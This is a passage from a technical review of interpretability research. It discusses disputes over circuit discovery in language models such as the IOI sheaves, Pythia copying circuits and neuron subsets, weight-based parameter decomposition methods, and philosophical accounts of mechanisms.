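| The same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a far larger effect than patching the whole layer, and most of that effect depended on a component of the direction that later weights map to zero. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect.

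Wu and colleagues reproduced the main pattern, with an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, but concluded from the 4% that DAS found nothing in the MLP, so there is no illusion to explain. They also criticise the other measure, because a model that barely prefers the right name can lose half of that preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this and replied that several components often contribute to the same behaviour, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

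Wu and colleagues have a stronger case about a second experiment, which tested facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Such a direction can succeed by learning to return the second fact's answer, and there is no reason to expect it to work for any other pair. The IOI map that failed on new names had the same weakness, and both sides would presumably now want a test on unseen cases.

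They also disagree about how to describe the effect in the MLP. Wu and colleagues regard it as a discovery about distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues concede that one can describe it without dormant pathways, as two signals about the names' positions that normally cancel out until patching changes one of them. They find this implausible because it would require such a pair in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

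## Competing circuits in language models

Wang and colleagues found their IOI circuit by hand. Researchers now mostly use automated searches, and repeating a search often produces a different circuit. They disagree about whether this means that a model has several mechanisms for one task or that the searches find different parts of the same mechanism.

### How the searches work

An automated search starts with a graph of the whole model, usually with attention heads and MLPs as nodes, and selects which edges to keep. For GPT-2 small, this graph has about 32,500 edges.

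ACDC works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the importance of every edge at once, then keeps the highest-ranked edges. Edge Pruning and DiscoGP keep the model's weights fixed and train a mask, a list of on/off switches with one per edge, until a small set of edges does the task. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports that learned masks gave more faithful circuits in GPT-2 than earlier methods did. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that learned masks also gave much smaller circuits than ranking by attribution did.

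The methods also differ in what they put in place of a deleted edge. Many use an average activation or one from a corrupted prompt, and these replacements can supply values that the computation needs. Suppose one head writes 1 if the answer is "Mary" and 0 if it is "John", and another head writes 2 on every prompt. A later neuron adds the two, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 for "Mary" and 0 for "John". Replacing the constant head's output with its average changes nothing, so the first head looks like the whole circuit. Replacing it with zero makes the neuron output 0 for both names, so the circuit has to include both heads.

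*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) introduced a stricter standard, the sheaf, which is a subgraph that still does the task when everything outside it contributes zero. In the example, the first head counts as a circuit, but a sheaf needs both heads. The paper reports that circuits found by patching methods such as ACDC do not work like the model when run in isolation.

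### Two subgraphs for one task

The researchers behind *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) looked for sheaves that do the same task with different edges. They used DiscoGP, which rewards three things: the sheaf does the task, the rest of the model can't do it, and the sheaf is small. After finding one sheaf, they ran the search again with an added penalty for reusing its edges:

$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{completeness}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}$$

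On the IOI task in GPT-2, this produced two sheaves:

| | Sheaf A | Sheaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the sheaf alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The sheaves share 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined total. The researchers call this close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. Without the penalty, two runs with different random seeds shared 18.5%. On eight other datasets, mostly about English grammar, the penalty produced pairs of sheaves that shared 5–11% of their edges and had at least 91% accuracy.

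These differences are mostly in the connections between nodes. Each IOI sheaf uses around 70% of the model's nodes, and the two share 64% of their combined nodes. The accuracy test is also lenient, since the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one. The full model favored the right name by an average of 3.56 logits on IOI, but a sheaf that favored it by only 0.1 on every prompt would still get 100%.

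The researchers then repeated the search 20 times with the penalty. The sheaves had 929 edges on average and accuracy above 99%. Together they used 7,382 edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20. If each run had picked its edges at random, the chance of even one edge appearing in all 20 would be practically zero, and those 11 edges alone had over 90% accuracy. So there is a tiny common core for this test, although the researchers take the small overlap as evidence that there is none.

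### A counting argument

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also offers a proof that low-overlap pairs should exist. The proof relies on there being more subgraphs than distinguishable results. Suppose ten edges each add a whole number from 0 to 9 to a score, and a subgraph keeps five of them. There are 252 such subgraphs but only 46 possible totals, from 0 to 45, which means many subgraphs must share totals.

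The proof treats the edges' effects on the output as additive. It rounds the outputs to a grid and shows that if there are enough subgraphs, two with little overlap must have outputs in the same cell. If the model's answer scores far enough above the alternatives, the small difference between those two outputs can't change the answer.

This is a good reason not to assume uniqueness, but it falls well short of explaining the IOI result. Two subgraphs in the same cell behave similarly, but both could be bad at the task. The proof also assumes that pruned models stay close to the full model and that effects add up roughly linearly. The linearity assumption is doubtful when the search removes 96% of the edges.

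The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of prompts. In the simplified graph that the proof uses, GPT-2 has 12 layers with 13 removable parts each, so its 156 parts give 2¹⁵⁶ subgraphs. Eighty prompts with two scores each would have 2¹⁶⁰ possible results even if each score could take only two values. A graph with more edges would have more subgraphs, but with enough prompts the possible results would still outnumber them.

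### The three-edge sheaf

Starting from the 11 common edges, the researchers searched for the smallest subgraph that still did the IOI task. They found a chain of three edges in which the input feeds the first MLP, the MLP feeds one attention head in layer 10, and that head feeds the output. With everything else set to zero, this chain chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

An attention head has separate inputs that determine where it attends and what it copies, and the chain supplies only the input for what to copy. The words in the prompt therefore can't affect where the head attends, so it presumably spreads its attention evenly. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. With even attention, it would lower the score of "John", which appears twice, about twice as much as that of "Mary", which appears once,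 so "Mary" would usually score higher. If this explanation is right, the chain solves IOI by a shortcut much cruder than the circuit Wang and colleagues described.

The researchers argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two cut it to about 31%, so the model needs at least two of the three to stay accurate.

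With all three edges banned, the search found no sheaf with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. It did find such sheaves when the task was split by the order of the names, but this split makes the task much easier. The right answer is always the first name in sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and always the second in sentences that begin "John and Mary". A subgraph can therefore get every answer right by copying the name in a fixed position, without detecting which name is repeated. The sheaves found after the split are thus weak evidence that the model has another way to do the original task.

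### Finding a mechanism or building one

A search that learns a mask may build a mechanism the model never uses, because choosing which connections to keep is a kind of training, even though the weights stay fixed. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports masks, which it calls supermasks, that gave untrained networks above-chance performance. That performance must have come from the masks, since the networks had never learned the task. The penalty on overlap makes this more of a concern because it pushes the search away from the edges it would otherwise choose.

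This objection has two decent replies. First, supermasks switch individual weights on and off, and GPT-2 small has about 124 million of them, so a mask over its 32,500 edges has far less freedom than a supermask. Second, Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the known circuits of two transformers built with Tracr, which compiles a program into a transformer's weights. But a compiled network contains little besides its program, so a search has few chances to assemble a different circuit.

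A more direct check is to run the same search on a network with random weights. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) used this control when pruning attention heads, to check that the subnetworks it found were not a by-product of pruning. If a GPT-2 with random weights also contained pairs of accurate IOI sheaves, the pairs in the trained model would not be evidence of competing mechanisms.

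### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether circuits that look different also do different things. In their main task, the model has to copy a sequence. Given "A B C D", some unrelated tokens and then "A B C", it should continue with "D". They drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the training data and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

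The circuits seem to specialise when compared by their edges. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared 37% of their combined edges, compared with 39% for circuits from the same band, a small but statistically reliable difference. Circuits for rarer tokens were also larger in every model except the smallest.

To isolate what the selected edges do, Bayat Makou and colleagues used edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that the search selected. Many studies use what these researchers call source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any node in the circuit. If a head has 50 outgoing edges and the search selected one, all 50 stay active. For the edges that appeared in all five conditions, accuracy was higher under source-level than edge-level evaluation, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A circuit can therefore look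 almost complete because of edges that the search rejected.

The edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Adding the edges found in just one band raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 on the others, so these edges help with copying in general. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit in every model except the smallest.

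They also swapped residual stream activations between prompts. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

A test that finds no difference might be insensitive, so they also tried theirs on models built to have two different mechanisms. They trained small transformers in which the first token determines whether the model copies from the prompt or uses a memorised table. In six of them, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the table on MLPs. The same search then found circuits that shared 21% of their edges across the two rules, compared with 79% within a rule. The edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

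This control makes the main result convincing: the differences between bands are not evidence of separate mechanisms. But whole circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer tokens scored 92% on common ones, while circuits for common tokens scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-token circuits. The asymmetry mostly reversed in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement. The tests also don't fully support the title's claim of "one mechanism". They show that the bands don't have separate mechanisms, but the model could still have two routes for copying that serve every band.

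### One circuit, several mechanisms

A single faithful circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with the whole circuit ablated, the mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit combined parts of both single-task circuits.

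The same thing may happen within what researchers call one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to IOI sentences, and tested whether each variant's circuit worked on the others. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. Two searches can therefore return different circuits because their prompts trigger different mixtures of mechanisms, and the results seem to conflict only if both are called "the circuit for IOI."

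### Which neurons changed the answer

In an example from Cammarata's essay on neurons, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar", the villain, to "Simba", the hero. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change needs and whether different neurons would also work. Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which are small enough to test all 4,096 subsets.

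In an experiment on capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other cities also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, like the head that always writes 2. Zero ablation showed that the model needs these neurons, but resampling gave no sign that they carry information about a particular city.

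The *Lion King* question was one of a set of two-step questions. Yavuz replaced 12 neurons' activations with their values from the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and the model answered "Simba". Four of the neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma 3 1B and eight in Llama 3.2 1B. On many questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

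These alternatives were more common when the model's margin for the right answer was smaller. Separate subsets worked in 13 of 15 cases where the margin was below 4 logits, compared with 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff after looking at some of the data and calls the result exploratory.

Simple addition would produce this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the preference by 1. If the preference starts at 3.5, any four neurons can change the answer, so the group can be split into three separate sets that each change it. If it starts at 6.5, changing the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap in a group of 12. The neurons do the same thing in both cases. Yavuz found that the real effects were roughly additive, so separate subsets need not be separate mechanisms.

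### Circuits that belong to no task in particular

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a circuit stays the same across examples of a task and whether it matters more for that task than for others. They studied six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the highest-ranked 10% of nodes, and they defined the task's circuit as the nodes selected in at least half of the examples. They did this once with heads and MLPs as nodes and once with individual neurons:

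| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs are consistent across examples but barely specific to their task. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of those were MLPs. Neuron circuits are specific to their task, but they vary from example to example. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE latents behaved much like neuron circuits.

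These figures come from one method of ranking nodes, a refinement of EAP. RelP, the method that Arora and colleagues used to find small neuron circuits, gave a similar contrast but different circuits. For heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, whereas the EAP refinement's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A circuit can therefore depend more on the method than on the task, so low overlap between circuits from different studies is poor evidence of competing mechanisms.

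### Four readings

A search can return several circuits for one task for at least four reasons:

| Reading | What it means | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Several routes do the task at once in the normal model | Removing either route does little, and removing both breaks the task |
| Backup | One route normally does the task, and other parts take over after damage | The other parts contribute much more after the damage than before |
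| Search noise | The search picks arbitrarily among edges that can replace one another | Repeated searches differ, but their circuits work equally well |
| Indeterminacy | There is no fact about which circuit is the right one | The rivals pass every reasonable test, including tests on the undamaged model |

The clearest evidence for redundancy is a study of Llama 2 7B, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, in which several pathways wrote the answer at the same time, each drawing on a different part of the text. The two IOI sheaves are much weaker evidence. If they were independent routes, removing sheaf A should leave sheaf B able to do the task. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%. Either the 96 edges they share are essential to both, or B doesn't work properly alongside the rest of the model.

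The standard example of backup is the IOI circuit's Backup Name Movers, which do little until someone ablates the main Name Movers. Researchers call this kind of self-repair, in which other heads or layers compensate for an ablated one, the Hydra effect.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* rejects this reading, arguing that its sheaves are already active in the normal model. The isolation test can't show this, because it sets 96% of the model's edges to zero, which does far more damage than an ordinary ablation. A part that matters only after damage could easily look essential in a sheaf. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure how much each sheaf's edges contribute in the intact model.

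Search noise is the best-supported explanation. ACDC's results change with the order in which it examines the heads in a layer, although that order has no effect on the model's computation. On IOI, runs that differed only in this order averaged 353 edges but had just 174 in common. In the largest Pythia model, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three searches on the same frequency band, yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's test prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend running several searches and keeping the edges that most of them select. But noise explains only why a search returns one acceptable circuit instead of another, not why so many are acceptable.

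The circuits differ partly because the standards for accepting them are too loose. When Edge Pruning's circuits were only required to get the IOI answer right, the least similar pair shared 6% of their edges. When they were required to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair shared 34%. We would expect this if the weak standard made the circuit non-identifiable, so stricter standards should be tried before concluding that there is no fact of the matter about which circuit is right.

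The case for real indeterminacy is strongest when many small effects add up. In the example with 12 equal neurons and a preference of 3.5, researchers could know exactly what each neuron contributes and still have no reason to call one set of four "the circuit" rather than another. No experiment on that model would favor one set, because the sets differ only in which neurons they contain. The indeterminacy is in which four neurons to name, and researchers could avoid it by reporting what all 12 contribute.

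## Dividing the weights instead of the activations

SAEs learn their parts from a network's activations. Parameter decomposition instead learns parts from the weights.

The argument for dividing the weights is that activations reflect the data as well as the network. For example, an SAE can learn a latent for "small" from a random network, and that latent comes from the text, since the network has learned nothing. The weights don't change with the input, so they seem a better place to look for parts that belong to the network.

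In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) adds that computations are more basic than representations. Sharkey calls the parts of a computation "mechanisms" and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Adam Shai objected in a comment that one could say much the same of circuits built from activation features, since researchers already expect features to have causal effects.

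The two approaches can still divide a network into different parts. In Filan's 2025 interview, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey describes a network that compresses its inputs into a small space, rotates the result and expands it again. Every input uses the whole rotation, so it would count as one mechanism, although it doesn't correspond to any property of the input.

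### The same weights with different data

The weights don't come already divided. As Sharkey acknowledges, infinitely many sets of parts add up to the same weights. For example, one can divide a small weight matrix by columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

or along the diagonals:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

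All four pieces have rank one, which means that each reads the incoming activation along a single direction and writes along a single direction. The first column piece reads along (1, 0) and writes along (2, 1). The first diagonal piece reads and writes along (1, 1). Their outputs depend on the input as follows:

| Input | Whole matrix | Column pieces | Diagonal pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) and (0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5) |
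| (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 0) and (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | (3, 3) and (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) and (−1, −2) | (0, 0) and (1, −1) |

Inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) each need one column piece but both diagonal pieces, while (1, 1) and (1, −1) each need one diagonal piece but both column pieces. A method that favors using few pieces per input would therefore divide the matrix into columns if the matrix only receives the first pair of inputs, and into diagonal pieces if it only receives the second. So the argument for weights is only partly right, because parameter decomposition depends on the data too. It does have an extra constraint, since its parts have to add up to the weights, which stay the same whatever data is used.

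Filan asked Sharkey whether the method would treat a car's steering wheel and speedometer as one part, since both are in use whenever the car is moving. Sharkey answered that this depends on which function of the car one wants to explain, and agreed that separating two mechanisms requires inputs that distinguish them. If every input uses the whole network, as may happen in models trained only on modular addition, the method would return the network undivided.

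### Four requirements

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* sets four requirements for the components:

- They add up to the network's original weights.
- As few as possible are necessary on any input.
- Every set that includes the necessary ones gives the same output as the full network.
- Each involves as little computational machinery as possible.

Without the last requirement, the whole network could count as a single component. The third is the least obvious. Suppose the small matrix receives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and call its column pieces A and B. The input (1, 1) needs both. One could try to get by with a single piece for (1, 1) by adding the first diagonal piece, C, and also its negative, −C, so that the four pieces still add up to the original matrix. One then declares that (1, 1) needs only C:

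| Pieces left on | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and −C | (3, 3) |
| C | (3, 3) |
| A and C | (5, 4) |
| A, B and C | (6, 6) |

C gives the right answer when everything else is off, but not when A is also on, so it fails the third requirement. Without this requirement, one could invent a separate piece for every text in the training data. Each piece would give the right output by itself, but together they would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works.

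The sheaves for the IOI task had to work for only one of the combinations that the third requirement covers, the one in which everything outside them is set to zero.

### From attribution to adversarial ablation

The first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in 2025. Each of its components is a full set of weights, as large as the network. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much every component influences the output, keeps the most influential ones, and trains them to reproduce the output without the rest. Researchers have to decide in advance how many to keep. In toy models, they could search for the number that gave the correct decomposition because they already knew it, but they don't know it for a language model.

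Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper and less sensitive to its settings. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Here $v_c$ is the direction that subcomponent *c* reads along and $u_c$ is the direction it writes along. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. For each input, a separate trained function estimates how necessary each subcomponent is, as a number $g$ from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by

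$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with $g = 1$ always stays fully on, while one with $g = 0$ can have any strength from off to fully on. A penalty on $g$ favours declaring subcomponents unnecessary, but a wrong declaration damages the output. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models that Bushnaq and colleagues tried, including two that were too hard for APD.

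Random masks can miss rare combinations that do a lot of damage. Suppose 100 supposedly unnecessary subcomponents each change a logit by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards. Random masks typically change the logit by about 0.3, because the effects mostly cancel. Switching off only the 50 that push downwards changes it by 5. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore also trains against masks optimised to do as much damage as possible.

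*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that a perfect adversary would be too strict. If some subcomponents have small effects only because features in superposition interfere with each other, we would want to call those subcomponents unnecessary, but the adversary could still combine them to change the output. In evaluations, the researchers therefore make the adversary use the same masks for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults. They have no general answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which ablations people would realistically perform, so the third requirement depends partly on what the decomposition is for.

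*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method. It looks for directions in weight space that reconstruct gradients, computed separately for each input, rather than the weights themselves.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The researchers applied the adversarial method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They gave its 24 attention and MLP matrices a total of 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them for each token. With only those switched on, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, the level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

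The decomposition meets the third requirement only approximately. Twenty steps of adversarial search changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, where zero means identical predictions. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2, so some combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents strongly affect the model's predictions.

The researchers compared their subcomponents with transcoders, sparse networks trained to compute an MLP's output from its input. Transcoders trained in the usual way lost more accuracy than subcomponents at the same sparsity, whether the researchers counted active parts or active parameters. But the usual method trains a transcoder only to reproduce its own layer's output, while the subcomponents are trained on the model's final output. When both were trained on the final output, the best transcoders did better than the subcomponents. One set raised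 the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the subcomponents. But those transcoders were trained on the original model's activations. When such transcoders instead received inputs containing one another's errors, the loss rose by about 3. The subcomponents raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in both conditions, and when the researchers replaced one layer at a time.

This is good evidence that the transcoders had partly adapted to their training conditions. The subcomponents are less able to do this, because any selection of them is a possible set of weights for the original architecture.

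Larger transcoder dictionaries split features, as larger SAE dictionaries do, but the number of subcomponents in use barely changed when the researchers made half, twice or four times the original number available. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count from the one above, while the transcoders used nearly every latent available.

In a second test, 57% of latents in a small transcoder had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents. This is weaker evidence, because the subcomponents may have had few matches of any kind. A match required a similarity above 0.5, and even two decompositions of the same size often fell short of that. The researchers measured this by averaging each part's similarity to its nearest neighbour in a run with a different seed:

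| Parts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Subcomponents' read directions | 0.52 |
| Subcomponents' write directions | 0.48 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Transcoder latents, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoder latents, trained on their own layer's output | 0.81 |

The figure for whole subcomponents is low because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their read directions times that of their write directions. It is still far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. But the runs match much more closely in the number of subcomponents than in the subcomponents themselves, which makes it harder to argue that the weights will reveal a single correct set.

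The researchers suggest that there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all faithful to the mechanisms. They also think faithfulness is probably more important than agreement between seeds. Poor training could equally explain the disagreement, especially since the decomposition doesn't yet withstand a strong adversary. Deciding between these explanations would require several runs that all meet the four requirements well and still disagree.

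### Attention spread over several heads

Subcomponents of the attention matrices can include weights from several heads. A head computes how much to attend to each token by comparing a query, computed from the current token, with keys computed from earlier tokens. In the model's second layer, one head places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and others do so to a lesser extent. Ablating one query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads, while ablating any other made no visible difference.

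This is good evidence that the heads share a computation, but not that the computation is indivisible. Dividing the subcomponent into a separate piece for each head would still give pieces that add up to the same weights. The second requirement counts against this division, because the subcomponent is necessary on 97% of tokens and most tokens would then need several pieces instead of one. As with the steering wheel and the speedometer, the data contain few cases that would separate the pieces.

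Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it matters mainly when an earlier "it" or "there" activates one of two matching key subcomponents. It works mostly through one attention head, with a smaller contribution from a second.

The researchers also traced how the model closes an angle bracket. After "< u , v", it gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Ablating the second layer's attention outputs at the last token, in the otherwise intact model, lowered this to 0.015. But when the researchers switched off everything they had judged unnecessary and made the same ablation, the probability stayed at about 1. Testing a circuit only in isolation can therefore make an important step look unnecessary. With adversarial masks, the ablation lowered the probability to 0.021, close to its effect in the intact model.

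### Changing the weights by hand

If subcomponents are real parts of the computation, changing one should have a predictable effect. The researchers chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that raises the logit for "o", so that the model would write surprised faces.

The edit worked but had side effects. The researchers compared it with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. With 947 examples, LoRA changed other text less than the hand edit did. With only 10 examples, LoRA did better than the hand edit near the emoticons but worse on text in general. The researchers call the edit a proof of concept and say they picked an easy case, because the model has a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

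The edit supports their account of when the subcomponent is active and what its write direction does. It is weaker evidence that the subcomponent is one of the network's own parts, because LoRA's additions also change behaviour predictably even though they weren't in the original network.

### Do the weights need activations?

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that researchers can't determine from the weights alone which of many possible decompositions the model uses. Their method learns features of the activations together with pieces of a weight matrix, and switches each piece on only when its feature is active. The pieces have to reproduce the matrix's output on real activations, but the method doesn't train them to add up to the matrix or to withstand partial ablation. Cao and colleagues tried those objectives and dropped them because the effects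 were mixed or negative.

Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models. For Gemma 2 2B, they gave a language model four texts that activated one of their pieces and one text that didn't belong, and it found the odd one out 62% of the time. With pieces from the adversarial method, it did so 20% of the time, no better than chance. This is a serious reason for caution about using the adversarial method on larger models, though the method may have failed because it is hard to train, not because the weights lack suitable parts. Clear descriptions also don't make Cao and colleagues' pieces a better account of the mechanisms, since their method drops two of the requirements meant to identify mechanisms.

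### What counts as simple

None of the four requirements specifies how to measure simplicity. APD summed smooth approximations of the ranks of a component's matrices. Sharkey told Filan that the team was not fully happy with this measure, partly because it treats layers as special.

The newer methods make every subcomponent rank one, but a rank-one matrix can still combine two jobs. If one subcomponent reads along (1, 0), another reads along (0, 1), and both write along the same direction, their sum is a rank-one subcomponent that reads along (1, 1). If no input uses both jobs, each input needs one subcomponent whether or not the two are merged, so the second requirement gives no reason to separate them.

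The adversarial method therefore adds a penalty for subcomponents that are necessary often. In the simplest case, a subcomponent that is necessary *s* times in a batch costs

$$s\log_2(1+s)$$

A subcomponent that is necessary 8 times incurs a penalty of about 25.4, while two that are necessary 4 times each incur about 18.6 together, so the penalty favours splitting. Researchers choose how strongly to apply it, and too weak a penalty tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated functions. The number of subcomponents in use therefore depends on this choice, though it may not depend much on the number available.

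### Which description to shorten

The idea behind these preferences is minimum description length, the principle that the best description of something is the shortest. An SAE favors short descriptions of activations, and parameter decomposition favors short descriptions of the weights that each input uses. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, including its nonlinear steps. A short list of weights is only a stand-in for that, and nobody yet has a general measure of how simple a computation is.

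The principle also doesn't settle how to balance error, description length and the complexity of the components. Allowing more error or more complicated components makes a shorter description possible. Sharkey told Filan that there may be no single best balance, only a range of solutions in which improving one quantity makes another worse.

The same problem comes up when researchers group subcomponents from different matrices into larger components. Their clustering method minimises

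$$\sum_i s_i\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big)$$

where *k* is the number of components, $s_i$ is how often component *i* is necessary, and $r_i$ is its total rank. The first term is the cost of naming a component from the list, and the second is the cost of describing its weights. A small α favours a few large components that recur across many texts, while a large α favours short explanations of individual texts.

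By the researchers' approximation, with α = 2, the method merges two equally common subcomponents among 10,000 if either is necessary at least about 23% of the times that the other is. With α = 10, the threshold is 60%. Whether they count as one part or two therefore depends on α, which the researchers did not tune carefully. They rarely used the clusters, because most subcomponents made sense individually. The method also groups subcomponents only by whether they are necessary on the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose query and key work on different tokens.

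The choice of inputs can determine how much of the network gets divided. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only what a network uses on chosen inputs and leaves everything else to one large component. Doing this for CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, took about 7% of the computation needed to fully decompose a four-layer model.

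### What Sharkey considers essential

Filan asked which parts of APD were essential. Sharkey was willing to replace the gradient-based attributions, the fixed number of active components and the definition of simplicity. He considered it essential to divide the weights into directions in weight space, but expected even the rule that the directions add up to the original weights to be one of several possible approaches.

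Filan also asked whether the method finds a true decomposition or just constructs the nicest one. Sharkey was undecided, and said that even someone who designed a toy network might prefer their own account of it only because it uses fewer or simpler parts than the alternatives. Researchers have to be "opinionated about what constitutes a good explanation". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls components that meet all four requirements strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but a footnote adds that this requires first accepting, philosophically, that such mechanisms exist in networks that aren't toys.

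## Parts, levels and mechanisms in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science have studied how biologists divide living things into working parts. These philosophers write mostly about cells and brains, but their accounts of what a mechanism is, and of what makes something part of one, can also be applied to neural networks. The accounts are a good starting point for deciding whether a network could have "ground truth" mechanisms.

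### What a mechanism is

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition. In one of their examples, a nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules, which drift across a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and drifting and binding are activities. A list of the entities wouldn't explain the signal. If we know that A leads to B and B to C, but not what B does to bring about C, the explanation is incomplete.

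William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen similarly define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) quotes their definition. The IOI circuit fits it well. Its parts are attention heads, one of the operations is making the Name Movers attend less to the repeated name, and the organisation is the order in which the heads pass information.

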